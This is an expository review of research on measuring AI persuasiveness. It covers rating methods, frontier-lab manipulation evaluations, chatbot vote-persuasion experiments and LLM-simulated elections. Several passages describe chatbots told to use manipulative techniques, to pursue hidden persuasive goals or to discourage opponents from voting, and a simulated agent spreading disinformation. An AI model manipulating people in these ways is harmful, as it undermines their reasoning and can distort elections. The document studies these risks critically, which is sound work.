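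A high persuasiveness rating may only mean that a message is well written. Readers may admire an argument without changing their view, or praise it because they already agreed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. It cites experiments on conversations about giving to charity, in which changing the chatbot's style altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their decisions to donate.

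The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe (2018) reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages to test whether the message rated as more persuasive was also the one that persuaded more. It was in 58% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. The margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so ratings could be slightly useful or not useful at all.

*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes. Defenders of ratings can cite this as evidence, but a correlation across people does not show that the better-rated message works better. In the following invented example, researchers randomly give each of six people one of two leaflets in favour of free buses. Each person rates the leaflet and then reports their support for the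 policy, both from 0 to 100.

| | First reader | Second reader | Third reader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet A, rating | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Leaflet A, support afterwards | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Leaflet B, rating | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Leaflet B, support afterwards | 45 | 65 | 85 | 65 |

Across the six readers, ratings and support have a correlation of 0.90, perhaps because people who support free buses also tend to rate leaflets about them highly. But a campaign that chose the leaflet with the higher rating would choose A, even though B left its readers more supportive. To find out whether they can use ratings to pick the better message, researchers have to compare average ratings with average effects across many messages, as O'Keefe did.

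### Asking experts

Political professionals do not seem to be much better than the public at predicting which messages persuade. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. According to AlphaGalileo's news release on the study, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, the researchers gathered 172 text messages, and both practitioners and members of the public performed barely better than chance.

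Forecasts are sometimes better than this. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. Their predictions correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. But all three groups overestimated the effects, so forecasts that help to rank messages may still be a poor guide to the size of their effects.

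Ratings also failed to identify more effective messages in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a set of studies from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants rated several messages as more persuasive than a standard public health message. The researchers then tested how four messages affected people's intentions to follow public health guidelines. All four led to stronger intentions than showing no message, but none was consistently more effective than the standard message.

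Measured attitudes have a better record as a substitute for behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. By contrast, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found a near-zero correlation for chatbots between support for petitions and signing them. This may be because conversations with different models differ in more ways than two versions of a leaflet do.

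Reviews sometimes combine attitude scales with ratings of persuasiveness. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) used the outcome in each study that was closest to a real change in belief or behaviour, but used perceived effectiveness when a study had measured nothing else. Such a combined figure partly reflects how much people liked the messages.

### Language models as judges

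A language model can rate thousands of messages in the time a person takes to read a few, so its ratings would be useful if they predicted persuasion. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to select replies made open models more persuasive, which is encouraging. But it was trained on conversations in which people's opinions had been measured, so its success does not show that a model without such training could pick the more persuasive text when asked.

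Researchers also use models for an easier task, identifying what a conversation contains. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten persuasion strategies. A research assistant also rated 100 of them, and the two sets of ratings correlated positively for every strategy, though agreement was lower for some, such as hedging.

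The researchers then compared these ratings with changes in opinion on the five-point scale. Each extra rating point for citing sources and numbers was associated with a change of only 0.007 scale points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Each extra point for urging the participant to take some action, such as calling a representative, was associated with a change of 0.379 scale points. Causation may run in reverse in the second case, since a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who have already changed their minds. Still, a judge that gave high marks to well-sourced arguments would have poorly predicted which of these conversations changed minds.

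### How AI laboratories test their own models

The dangerous abilities that AI companies test for in new models have included persuasion. In 2024, OpenAI classed its o1 model as a medium risk for political persuasion. According to Chen and colleagues, it based this mainly on how persuasive raters thought messages were. They argue that this method could greatly overestimate or underestimate the real risk.

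In a 2024 Anthropic study, Durmus and colleagues measured how much an argument changed participants' support for a claim, such as that college athletes should not receive salaries. Participants rated their support, read an argument by a human or a model, and then rated their support again. Chen and colleagues accept this as a measure of actual persuasion but criticise the comparison with human writers. Repeat participants were much more common among those who read human arguments, and the analysis compared arguments across different claims, which may have biased the result.

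In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. A model reaches the framework's "critical capability level" for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Beyond this level, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

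Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described a test against this level. Some of the 610 participants talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read flashcards with common arguments. The company measured people's views before and after, and whether they would donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. It used manipulative techniques more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models' effects did not differ significantly, and the company concluded that the new model had not reached the critical level.

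The study was too small to show that the two models were equally effective. The persuasive condition had 421 participants in total. Even with that many people per model, and assuming that about half of them changed, the study would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 10 percentage points or more.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, extended the test to 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with separate studies on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their views from 0 to 100, and the researchers then recoded the changes. For people who started on the opposite side from the model, they counted "flips" across the midpoint of 50. For everyone else, they counted any strengthening of belief in the model's direction. A move from 51 to 49 can therefore count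 as a flip while a move from 95 to 55 does not, and a one-point gain counts as much as a 30-point gain.

The results are odds ratios. If 20% of people flip after reading the cards, the odds of flipping are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 33% flip after talking with the model, the odds are about 0.5, and the odds ratio is about 2. A rise from 2% to 4% also gives a ratio of about 2, so the ratio alone does not show how many people flipped.

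The cards were one-sided and argued for the same outcome as the model would have. A ratio of 1 therefore means that the model was as persuasive as the cards, and both could still be quite persuasive. In the health study, one version of the chatbot was less likely than the cards to strengthen beliefs. The researchers found that the cards worked unusually well in that study, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other people.

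The study also tested whether counting manipulative techniques could replace measuring their effects. In one condition, the model was explicitly told to use such techniques. In another, it had only a hidden goal and was told not to deceive. In the public policy conversations, a language model judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of replies in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Both versions persuaded people more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, although the model may have used them more with people who were resisting.

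Akbulut and colleagues conclude that laboratories should measure the techniques and their effects separately. Google DeepMind relies mainly on the effects for the critical level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, still describes the level as exploratory and the research as early. The level refers to severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, which explains the comparison with flashcards. But an odds ratio from a survey has no fixed relation to harm in society, so how large a ratio should trigger an alert is still a matter of judgement.

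## Vote questions and mock ballots put to human participants

A secret ballot hides how each person voted, so researchers ask participants how they would vote. In their US experiment, Lin and colleagues told participants to imagine that the 2024 presidential election was that day and asked "who would you vote for, if anyone?" Participants could pick Harris, Trump or a third-party candidate, choose one of three ways of not voting (such as staying at home in protest), or decline to answer.

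Researchers also use questions that stop short of asking for a vote, and then need a rule for turning the answers into one:

| Question | What participants do | How researchers can count votes |
|---|---|---|
| Vote intention | Pick a candidate or say they would not vote | Count the answers |
| Candidate preference | Place themselves between two candidates on a 0–100 scale | Count each side of 50 as votes |
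| Split of 100% | Divide 100% between two candidates | Give the vote to whoever gets more than 50% |
| Voting likelihood | Rate their chance of voting from 0 to 100 | Weight each vote by this chance, or drop unlikely voters |
| Ballot-measure support | Answer from "strongly no" to "strongly yes" | Count answers above the midpoint as yes |
| Hypothetical candidate | Say whether they would back an invented candidate with a stated position | Count those who would |

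### From a shift in opinion to a margin

A shift on a scale changes a vote only when it carries someone across the midpoint. If everybody moves the same distance, then roughly:

change in vote share = shift in points × share of people at each point near 50

If 1% of participants are at each point near the middle of a 0–100 scale, a 3-point shift moves about 3% of participants across the middle. In a polarised sample, where most people are near 0 or 100, perhaps only 0.2% are at each point near the middle, and the same shift changes 0.6% of votes.

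Election results usually appear as a margin, which is one candidate's share minus the other's. In an invented example, 1,000 people start with 480 for candidate A, 480 for candidate B and 40 undecided, and then ten people change:

| Change by ten people | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From B to A | 490 | 470 | 2 |
| From undecided to A | 490 | 480 | 1 |
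| From B to not voting | 480 | 470 | 1 |
| From 5 to 25 on a 0–100 scale of preference for A | 480 | 480 | 0 |

A person who switches candidates moves the margin twice as far as an undecided person who chooses a candidate, because switching takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. A 4-point change in the margin may therefore mean that only 2% of people switched.

### An early mock ballot

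In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied whether models influence voters without being instructed to. They first found that 18 models overwhelmingly chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump when asked to vote. They then recruited 935 registered US voters through an online survey platform, with quotas of 30% Republicans, 30% Democrats and 40% independents. Of these, 695 had a five-exchange conversation with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo.

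The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to include their "own subjective thoughts" on the two candidates' policies in every reply, but did not tell them to persuade anyone or favour a side. A chatbot without those instructions might offer fewer opinions, so the experiment shows the influence of models told to give their views, not of ordinary chatbot use. All three models leaned towards Biden in these conversations, even with Trump supporters.

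The 240 people in the control group wrote about why they preferred their candidate and what they thought of both candidates' policies on the economy, healthcare, immigration and foreign affairs. Unlike a chat about dogs, this task made them think about the election too, but only the treatment group read a model's replies.

Before and after the task, participants divided 100% between Biden and Trump. The researchers counted anyone who gave a candidate more than 50% as that candidate's voter, and an even split as neutral. The 695 people who talked with a model produced these counts:

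| | Biden | Trump | Neutral | Biden's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 317 | 312 | 66 | 0.7% |
| After | 333 | 301 | 61 | 4.6% |

Only 36 people, or 5.2%, changed category. Sixteen neutral participants moved to Biden and two to Trump. Eight Trump supporters became neutral and five switched to Biden, while five Biden supporters became neutral. Since a switch between candidates counts twice, the change in the margin is

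(16 − 2 + 8 + 2 × 5 − 5) ÷ 695 = 27 ÷ 695 = 3.9 percentage points

Five of the 695 people switched from one candidate to the other. The result does not depend on the cut-off. The margin rose from 0.3% to 3.7% when the researchers treated everyone between 40% and 60% as neutral, and from 0.7% to 4.0% when the neutral zone ran from 30% to 70%.

### What the change in margin can support

Potter and colleagues describe the change as larger than many effects of traditional campaigning, but acknowledge that differences in outcomes and methods make direct comparison difficult. The 36 changes imply a standard error of about 1 percentage point and a 95% interval of 1.9 to 5.9 points for the change in margin, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

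That interval covers only the people who talked with a model, and it compares their later answers with their first. For the average split, Potter and colleagues instead compared the treatment group with the control group. Relative to the control group, Llama 3 raised the share given to Biden by 1.5 points, Claude 3 by 1.7 and GPT-4 by 2.3, and all three intervals exclude zero. Across the whole treatment group, Biden's average share rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. This rise of 1.6 points is slightly smaller than the average effect relative to the control group, which implies that the control group, who only wrote, did not drift towards Biden.

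The 4-point change in margin is much less certain once the control group is included. If the control group's margin had not changed, and its members had been as likely to change category as the people who talked with a model, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 8 points. People who only write down their views probably change category less often, which would narrow the interval, but the experiment was too small to measure a change of this size well.

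The study also did not assign all participants to groups at random. Of the 750 responses from people who talked with a model, the researchers collected 300 in mid-May 2024 and 450 on 21 June. Of the 250 control responses, they collected 200 on 6 and 7 June and 50 on 21 June. On 30 May, between the first two rounds, a New York jury convicted Trump of falsifying business records. The groups had similar demographics and first answers, and the regression adjusted for the split in first answers, but neither fully replaces random assignment.

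The party quotas produced the starting margin of 0.7%, so it does not estimate how Americans would have voted. The change in the margin also depends on the number of undecided people. The 66 neutral participants made up less than a tenth of the treatment group but supplied 14 of the 27 net votes. If there had been half as many and they had responded in the same way, the margin would have moved by about 3 points instead of 3.9.

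The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a short conversation with an opinionated model can shift stated preferences by about 2 points out of 100. It does not show that chatbots would have moved the 2024 election result by 4 points. Biden withdrew on 21 July, so the contest it simulated never took place.

### Opposing chatbots in the 2024 US election

Lin and colleagues ran their US experiment with 2,306 participants from 22 August to 5 September 2024, after Harris had replaced Biden. They randomized which candidate the chatbot favoured and whether the conversation was about a policy issue or a candidate's personal qualities. The experiment had no control group.

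The groups that talked with opposing chatbots ended 2.9 points apart in candidate preference (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7). The gap was about 3.8 points when the conversation concerned policy and about 2 when it concerned personal qualities. Vote intentions, adjusted for people's first answers, were as follows:

| | Harris | Trump | Other answers | Harris's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the pro-Harris chatbot | 51.6% | 38.8% | 9.7% | 12.8 |
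| After the pro-Trump chatbot | 48.5% | 41.0% | 10.5% | 7.5 |
| Difference (percentage points) | 3.06 | −2.22 | −0.8 | 5.28 |

The margin differed by 5.28 percentage points (3.06 + 2.22). Even if the errors in the two estimates always pushed the margin in the same direction, the 95% interval for this difference would be about 2.8 to 7.8, which is clearly above zero.

Like the 17-point gap in the bus example, the 5.28 points combine the effects of two opposing chatbots, so one campaign could not produce them alone. The average effect of the two chatbots on the margin is half that, 2.64 points. Harris's share rose by 2.13 points among people who talked with her chatbot, and Trump's rose by 1.41 among those who talked with his, but either figure could include changes that would have happened anyway.

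Both groups favoured Harris by a wide margin, but Trump won the election. The levels of support therefore reflect who joined the survey more than the electorate.

The vote-intention analysis was exploratory, but the result is less likely to be due to chance because the researchers found larger effects when they repeated the vote question in Canada and Poland, where their tables list the main vote analyses as preregistered.Also, removing 65 people who failed an attention check barely changed the original estimates, which makes a chance finding less likely too.

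### Canada, Poland and the form of the ballot

The Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants and compared chatbots that supported the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, with chatbots that supported the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. The Polish experiment had 2,118 participants and made the same comparison for Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. In both countries, Lin and colleagues also varied how the models argued, for instance by forbidding them to use facts and evidence. The figures below cover only the 766 Canadian and 523 Polish participants whose chatbots had the standard instructions. Each figure is the difference between the groups whose chatbots supported opposing candidates.

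| Election | Preference (0–100 scale) | Vote shares (percentage points) | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | Harris 3.06, Trump 2.22 | 5.3 |
| Canada | 10.0 | Carney 8.43, Poilievre 9.81 | 18.2 |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.48, Nawrocki 6.25 | 15.7 |
| Poland, runoff | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 11.37, Nawrocki 13.25 | 24.6 |

The two Polish rows describe the same people after the same conversations. Poland holds a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody wins a majority, so the researchers asked about both rounds. About half of the participants named neither Trzaskowski nor Nawrocki in the first round, but only about 15% did so when the choice was limited to those two. A conversation that makes Nawrocki someone's second choice shows up only in the runoff answer. The form of the ballot alone changed the gap in margin by 9 points.

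Canadians vote for a local member of parliament, not a prime minister, so the researchers had to adapt the question. They asked participants which party they would choose on the ballot in their own district. A shift in national support wins seats only where the local race is close, so the 18-point gap can't be converted into a number of seats. The same problem arises in the US, where a few closely divided states decide presidential elections.

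The Canadian instructions ranked in the same order on the vote question as on the preference scale. Without facts and evidence, the preference gap fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points and the vote margin gap from 18.2 to 7.3 points. Most of the reduction in the margin gap came from Poilievre's share, and the reduction in Carney's was not statistically significant.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller in the US because voters already knew a great deal about Trump and because a two-party contest may leave less room for preferences to shift. The American instructions may also have produced a muddled message, since a model talking with an opponent's supporter had to both win that person over and make them less likely to vote. The researchers dropped the task of discouraging voting in Canada, so the difference between the two countries partly reflects a change in the treatment.

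### Voting likelihood near its ceiling

Before the conversation, the median American participant gave their chance of voting as 100%, so at least half of the sample could not report an increase. Actual turnout is much lower, with about a third of eligible Americans not voting in recent presidential elections. This gap suggests that the survey attracted keen voters, that people overstated their intentions, or both.

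Still, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot reported a likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher than those who talked with the pro-Harris one. The corresponding gap among Harris supporters was 2.1 points. Among people whose initial likelihood was below 100%, the gaps were 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. The chatbots were instructed to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, but those supporters' stated likelihood did not change significantly.

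If stated likelihoods of voting were accurate, these gains would also affect the margin. Suppose two candidates have equally many supporters and 90% of each camp votes. If a chatbot raises turnout in one camp to 92%, that camp's candidate wins by 2 ÷ 182, or 1.1 percentage points, without anyone changing sides.

The Canadian results on this measure could easily be misread as evidence of mobilisation. Among Carney supporters who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot, the likelihood of voting rose by 5.4 points for those who had started below 100% and fell by 1.2 points for those who had started at 100%. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern without any persuasion. Compared with Carney supporters who had talked with the opposing chatbot, the gain was 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.7.

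In Poland, the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot raised the likelihood of voting among Trzaskowski's supporters by 4.4 points compared with the pro-Nawrocki chatbot. The pro-Nawrocki chatbot had no significant effect on how likely Nawrocki's supporters were to vote.

### A ballot measure in Massachusetts

In the week before the November 2024 election, Lin and colleagues ran a separate experiment on Question 4, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. The 501 participants gave their position from 0, for strongly no, to 100, for strongly yes. To avoid ceiling effects, the researchers matched the treatment to the starting position:

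| Starting position | Comparison | Participants | Difference in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Pro-measure chatbot against control conversation | 99 | 14.8 |
| 20 to 80 | Pro-measure chatbot against anti-measure chatbot | 193 | 22.7 |
| Above 80 | Anti-measure chatbot against control conversation | 209 | −5.6 |

Two opposing chatbots together produced the 22.7 points in the middle row, so each had an average effect of about 11 points. This is smaller than the estimated effect on strong opponents, but that estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 6.0 to 23.7.

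Even a 15-point shift may change few votes here. According to the regression, strong opponents who talked with the pro-measure chatbot ended, on average, between 22 and 29 out of 100, depending on where they started, which is still a clear no. The people who could plausibly decide a referendum are those between 20 and 80, but the researchers analysed their answers only as points on the scale, so the experiment provides no estimate of how the result would have changed.

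Answers to other survey questions suggest that participants responded to the arguments and did not just mark everything higher. In the middle group, the gap between the two chatbots was 16 points on legalising psychedelics in general and 9 on legalising drugs in general. On cannabis it was under 3 points and not distinguishable from zero.

### Policy attitudes and support for a candidate

In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could change Americans' policy attitudes on immigration (1,862 participants) and on teachers' personal views in the classroom (1,819 participants). Participants in the treatment groups read a generic message, read a message tailored to them, argued with the model for six turns, or had a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model drew out their own reasons for changing position.

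All four treatments moved policy attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the scale on average. The researchers had predicted that the motivational interview would work best and the generic message worst, but they found no clear differences, although their samples were large enough to detect a gap of 2 points. The average participant moved closer to the other side's position but usually did not become more willing to see that side's views as reasonable.

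Argyle and colleagues treated vote intention as a secondary outcome, calling it "an imperfect proxy for behavior", and did not predict which way it would move. Their caution is reasonable because a new opinion on immigration can affect a vote only if the voter knows which candidate shares it and cares enough to set aside party loyalty and every other issue. Asking about a hypothetical candidate who holds the new position gives voters the knowledge they might otherwise lack. But if the question omits the candidate's party, it leaves out one of the main influences on real votes and will probably exaggerate how much a change of opinion affects them.

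### The referees' objections

In the reviews *Nature* published for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee worried about partisans whose ratings only fell from 100 to 98, and asked how many people had crossed 50. Lin and colleagues agreed that such small changes probably don't change votes, but pointed to the vote question, where answers shifted by about 2 percentage points in the US and by about 10 among people in Canada and Poland who had not initially supported the chatbot's candidate.

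That answer shows that some votes moved, but the figures give only the net change. The group that talked with Harris's chatbot had roughly 1,150 members, so a gain of 2.13 points is about 25 people. It could be that 25 moved towards Harris and none moved away, or that 60 moved towards her and 35 away. A table of first choices against final choices, like the breakdown of the 36 changes in Potter and colleagues' experiment, would show how many moved in each direction.

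Another referee doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale would matter in a prominent national election, where many other messages compete for attention. Lin and colleagues again cited the vote question and the larger effects in Canada and Poland, and argued that such models could influence results if campaigns used them at large scale. But the effects in Canada and Poland do not change the size of the American effect, and the experiments did not test whether a campaign could reach voters at that scale.

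Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the paper and later wrote the commentary in *Nature*, objected that the preference scale makes people weigh one candidate against the other, which might inflate the effect. They also noted that a score of 50 could mean that someone likes both candidates, dislikes both or doesn't care. In Potter and colleagues' study, participants felt warmer towards both candidates after their conversations, by 0.28 points out of 10 for Biden and 0.12 for Trump, but asking them to split 100% between the two could record only a move towards Biden.

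Lin and colleagues replied that responses to the vote question, which offered more than two options, had shifted by a similar amount. Among US participants who chose one of the two main candidates, Harris's share was 57.1% in one group and 54.2% in the other. This gap of 2.9 percentage points matches the 2.9-point gap on the preference scale, so there is little sign that the forced contrast inflated the result.

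Referees also noted that the researchers had not observed turnout or any other real behaviour. Lin and colleagues answered that they had debriefed participants before the election to avoid influencing it, and they acknowledged in the published paper that they had relied on self-reports. Nature Asia (2025) also cautioned in a press summary that the effects might not recur in real politics, on the grounds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the researchers had told participants that the AI was neutral.

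### Checking answers against real votes

Lin, Potter and Argyle and their colleagues all relied on what participants said they would do. Data on actual votes would also be useful, because the results may differ. In earlier research on targeted political messages, cited by Argyle and colleagues, Dobber and co-authors obtained different results for candidate support, party support, vote intention and actual votes.

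Election offices in the United States keep records of who voted, so a study could match consenting participants to these records after polling day and compare turnout between the treatment and control groups. The records don't show whom anyone voted for. To measure vote choice, researchers would have to randomly assign whole neighbourhoods to a chatbot campaign or to no campaign and compare the official counts.

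Either approach needs far more people than a survey of opinions. If 70% of the control group votes, then with the same statistical standards as before and no adjustment for past voting, detecting a 2-point rise in turnout takes about 8,200 people per group. With about 1,150 people per group, the US experiment could have reliably detected only a rise of more than 5 points. Debriefing participants before polling day, by telling them that a model had been trying to persuade them, protects their votes but may undo the effect that the turnout records would be used to measure.

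## Elections simulated with language models as voters

Some simulated elections have no human participants. Researchers write a persona for each voter, such as a married woman in her late forties who lives in Wisconsin and has a given income, and instruct a language model to answer as that person would. The simulated voter then reads campaign posts on an imitation social network or talks with a persuader model. Software asks each simulated voter for its choice, often at several points, and counts the answers. The researchers treat the change in the count, or the difference from a run without the campaign, as the persuasive effect.

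Simulating voters with language models is fast and cheap. In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) simulated 24 hours of social media use by 20 voters in under two and a half hours, for $10. Researchers can also test disinformation that would be unethical to try on real voters. Simulations cover whole networks, while a participant in a survey experiment chats alone and can't pass an argument on to friends. Researchers can also run the same society twice, with and without a campaign, whereas a real person is only ever in one condition.

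Puelma Touzel and colleagues demonstrated their system with a mayoral election in an invented town. Bradley, who promised environmental regulation, began ahead of Bill, who promised tax breaks. In one run, the researchers told one agent to win votes for Bill with disinformation. Among 20 agents, Bradley's lead vanished within about five half-hour steps, but among 100 agents the manipulator had little effect. Bradley's lead also disappeared in the run without a manipulator, but more slowly. The difference could easily be chance, because one vote among 20 agents is about 5 percentage points and the researchers describe just one run for each condition and size.

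### ElecTwit

In *ElecTwit*, Bao (2026) simulated an election on an imitation of X. Eight models played 16 voters, who could post, reply and like during nine hourly steps a day. Each voter had scores from −100 to 100 on six political topics and five personality traits, and kept a diary that served as its memory. The two candidates had nearly opposite scores. Another model invented news, including scandals about whichever candidate was leading. Voters could vote or abstain at the end of each day. On the last day they were required to choose one of the candidates, but a few still abstained.

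Bao ran 11 elections. In six of them, the voters' backgrounds stayed the same while Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku took turns as candidates. Gemini won all four of its contests, GPT-4.1 mini won two of four and Claude won none. If every contest had been a coin toss, one of the three models would have won all four of its contests about 19% of the time. When Bao varied the backgrounds over six contests between Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, each model won twice and the other two contests were ties. Bao accepts that Gemini's success may be due to chance.

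The simulated voters showed little tendency to choose the candidate with a background like their own, although Bao considers the evidence inconclusive. If the personas barely affected the votes, the experiment measured how eight models respond to campaign posts rather than how different kinds of voters do. Every run had two active candidates, so the experiment had no comparison group from which to calculate a persuasive effect.

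Some of the behaviour was unlike any human election. The simulated voters became fixated on "ink", apparently meaning signed policy documents, and rallied around the slogan "no ink, no vote". This is interesting for studying how models influence one another, as *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) does. But Bao had no human data to show whether people would respond similarly to the same posts.

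### A rerun of the Facebook turnout experiment

When researchers simulate an experiment already run on people, they can compare the simulated results directly with the human ones. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) simulated a study of 61 million Facebook users by Bond and co-authors. In the original study, Facebook showed some users a reminder to vote on election day and others the same reminder with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Only the reminder with pictures of friends raised turnout.

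Shirani and Bayati gave 20,000 simulated users demographic profiles from US census data and placed them in a real network of Twitter accounts. Users with more education and more demanding jobs ran on more capable versions of GPT-4.1. They read short feeds, reacted to posts and rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 4. Treated users saw a banner urging them to vote, and the social version added a list of accounts they followed that planned to vote. On election day, each simulated user answered 1 if it had voted and 0 if not.

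| | Facebook experiment | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the social message on turnout (percentage points) | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| Effect of the message without friends (percentage points) | None detected | 1.2 when every user saw it |
| Votes gained through the network for each vote gained directly | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| Time of exposure | Election day | From 30 days before |

The simulation correctly ranked the social message above the plain one, but it made the direct effect ten times too large and the network's contribution far too small. A researcher who used the simulated effect to plan the Facebook experiment would have recruited about a hundredth of the people required, according to the sample-size formula given earlier.

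Shirani and Bayati suggest that the direct effect was larger because exposure lasted a month and there were no real-world distractions, and that the network effect was smaller because there was no face-to-face contact. These explanations are plausible, but the models may also simply have followed the banner directly above the question. Their training data probably included accounts of the famous original study too, so even the correct ranking is weaker evidence.

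The researchers also conclude that simulated users' intentions reliably predicted their votes. But the election-day prompt repeated each user's latest stated likelihood and told the model to consider it, so the design largely guaranteed the agreement.

### Whether simulated voters change their minds as people do

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used language models to rerun an experiment in which people rated a political statement from 0 to 4, saw other participants' ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. The researchers built a "digital twin" of each of 341 participants from their demographics and personality scores, and showed each twin exactly what that participant had seen. They repeated this with 12 open models.

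The twins' first answers differed from those of the people they simulated. The human average was about 2.25, while the models' averages ranged from 0.86 to 3.10. Even the best model's first answers had a correlation of only 0.31 with those of the matching people. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and models trained to reason before answering tended to disagree with them, perhaps because they detected errors that their human counterparts had missed.

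The twins also conformed more than people did. Among people, the gap between their own rating and others' average correlated at about 0.32 with how far they moved towards that average. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. An election simulated with such voters would probably exaggerate how far opinions spread from voter to voter. Richer personas might do better, but larger models were not consistently closer to people.

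A test on written arguments gave similarly poor results. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, and asked eight models to judge each reply as if they were the person who had posted. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored between 0.079 and 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and GPT-5.5 did best.

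Some models changed their views too rarely and others too often, so the choice of model alone could decide whether a simulated campaign succeeds. Averaging over models would not solve this, because their judgments matched one another's much more closely than they matched people's. New material made a reply more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. The task is hard, though, because a single post reveals little about its author, and the author may never have read some of the unsuccessful replies.

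Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants to report their belief after every message from GPT-5 in a conversation. About half barely changed their belief. The others changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reversed, ending about 44 points out of 100 from where they had started.

The researchers then built a simulated persuadee that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs. For each topic, a Bayesian network links the main claim to a few supporting beliefs, such as that short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each incoming message into arguments, and the network raises or lowers the probabilities of the beliefs those arguments concern. The language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. A GPT-5.4 judge rated these conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness,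 compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for an ordinary model playing the persuadee.

That rating may partly reflect a language model's assumptions about how people talk. When the network and the ordinary model were compared with the final beliefs of real people on a single topic, their average errors were almost the same, at 14.3 and 14.5 points. The better evidence against ordinary models is that a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or false, moved them 7.6 points more than GPT-5 did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the simulated persuadee by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one.

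The choice of simulated persuadee therefore changed which persuader looked best. The repeater ranked second of six when the persuadee was the ordinary model and last when it was the network. The last-place ranking is more believable, but Moore and colleagues did not test all six persuaders on people, so the rest of the network's ranking is unconfirmed.

### Where the errors come from

A model's political lean is one cause of error in simulated elections. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o vote as synthetic residents of US states. When given only demographic profiles, the model understated the Republican share of the 2024 two-party vote by 21 percentage points. Asking it to infer each person's ideology first, and adding information about the candidates, reduced this bias to 3 points.

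The lean can make one side's arguments work better, and it cancels out of the persuasive effect only if it is the same with and without a campaign. In one of Moore and colleagues' simulations, a persuadee who started at 1 out of 100 on restoring felons' right to vote rose to 93 when the persuader argued for it, while one who started at 99 did not move when the persuader argued against it.

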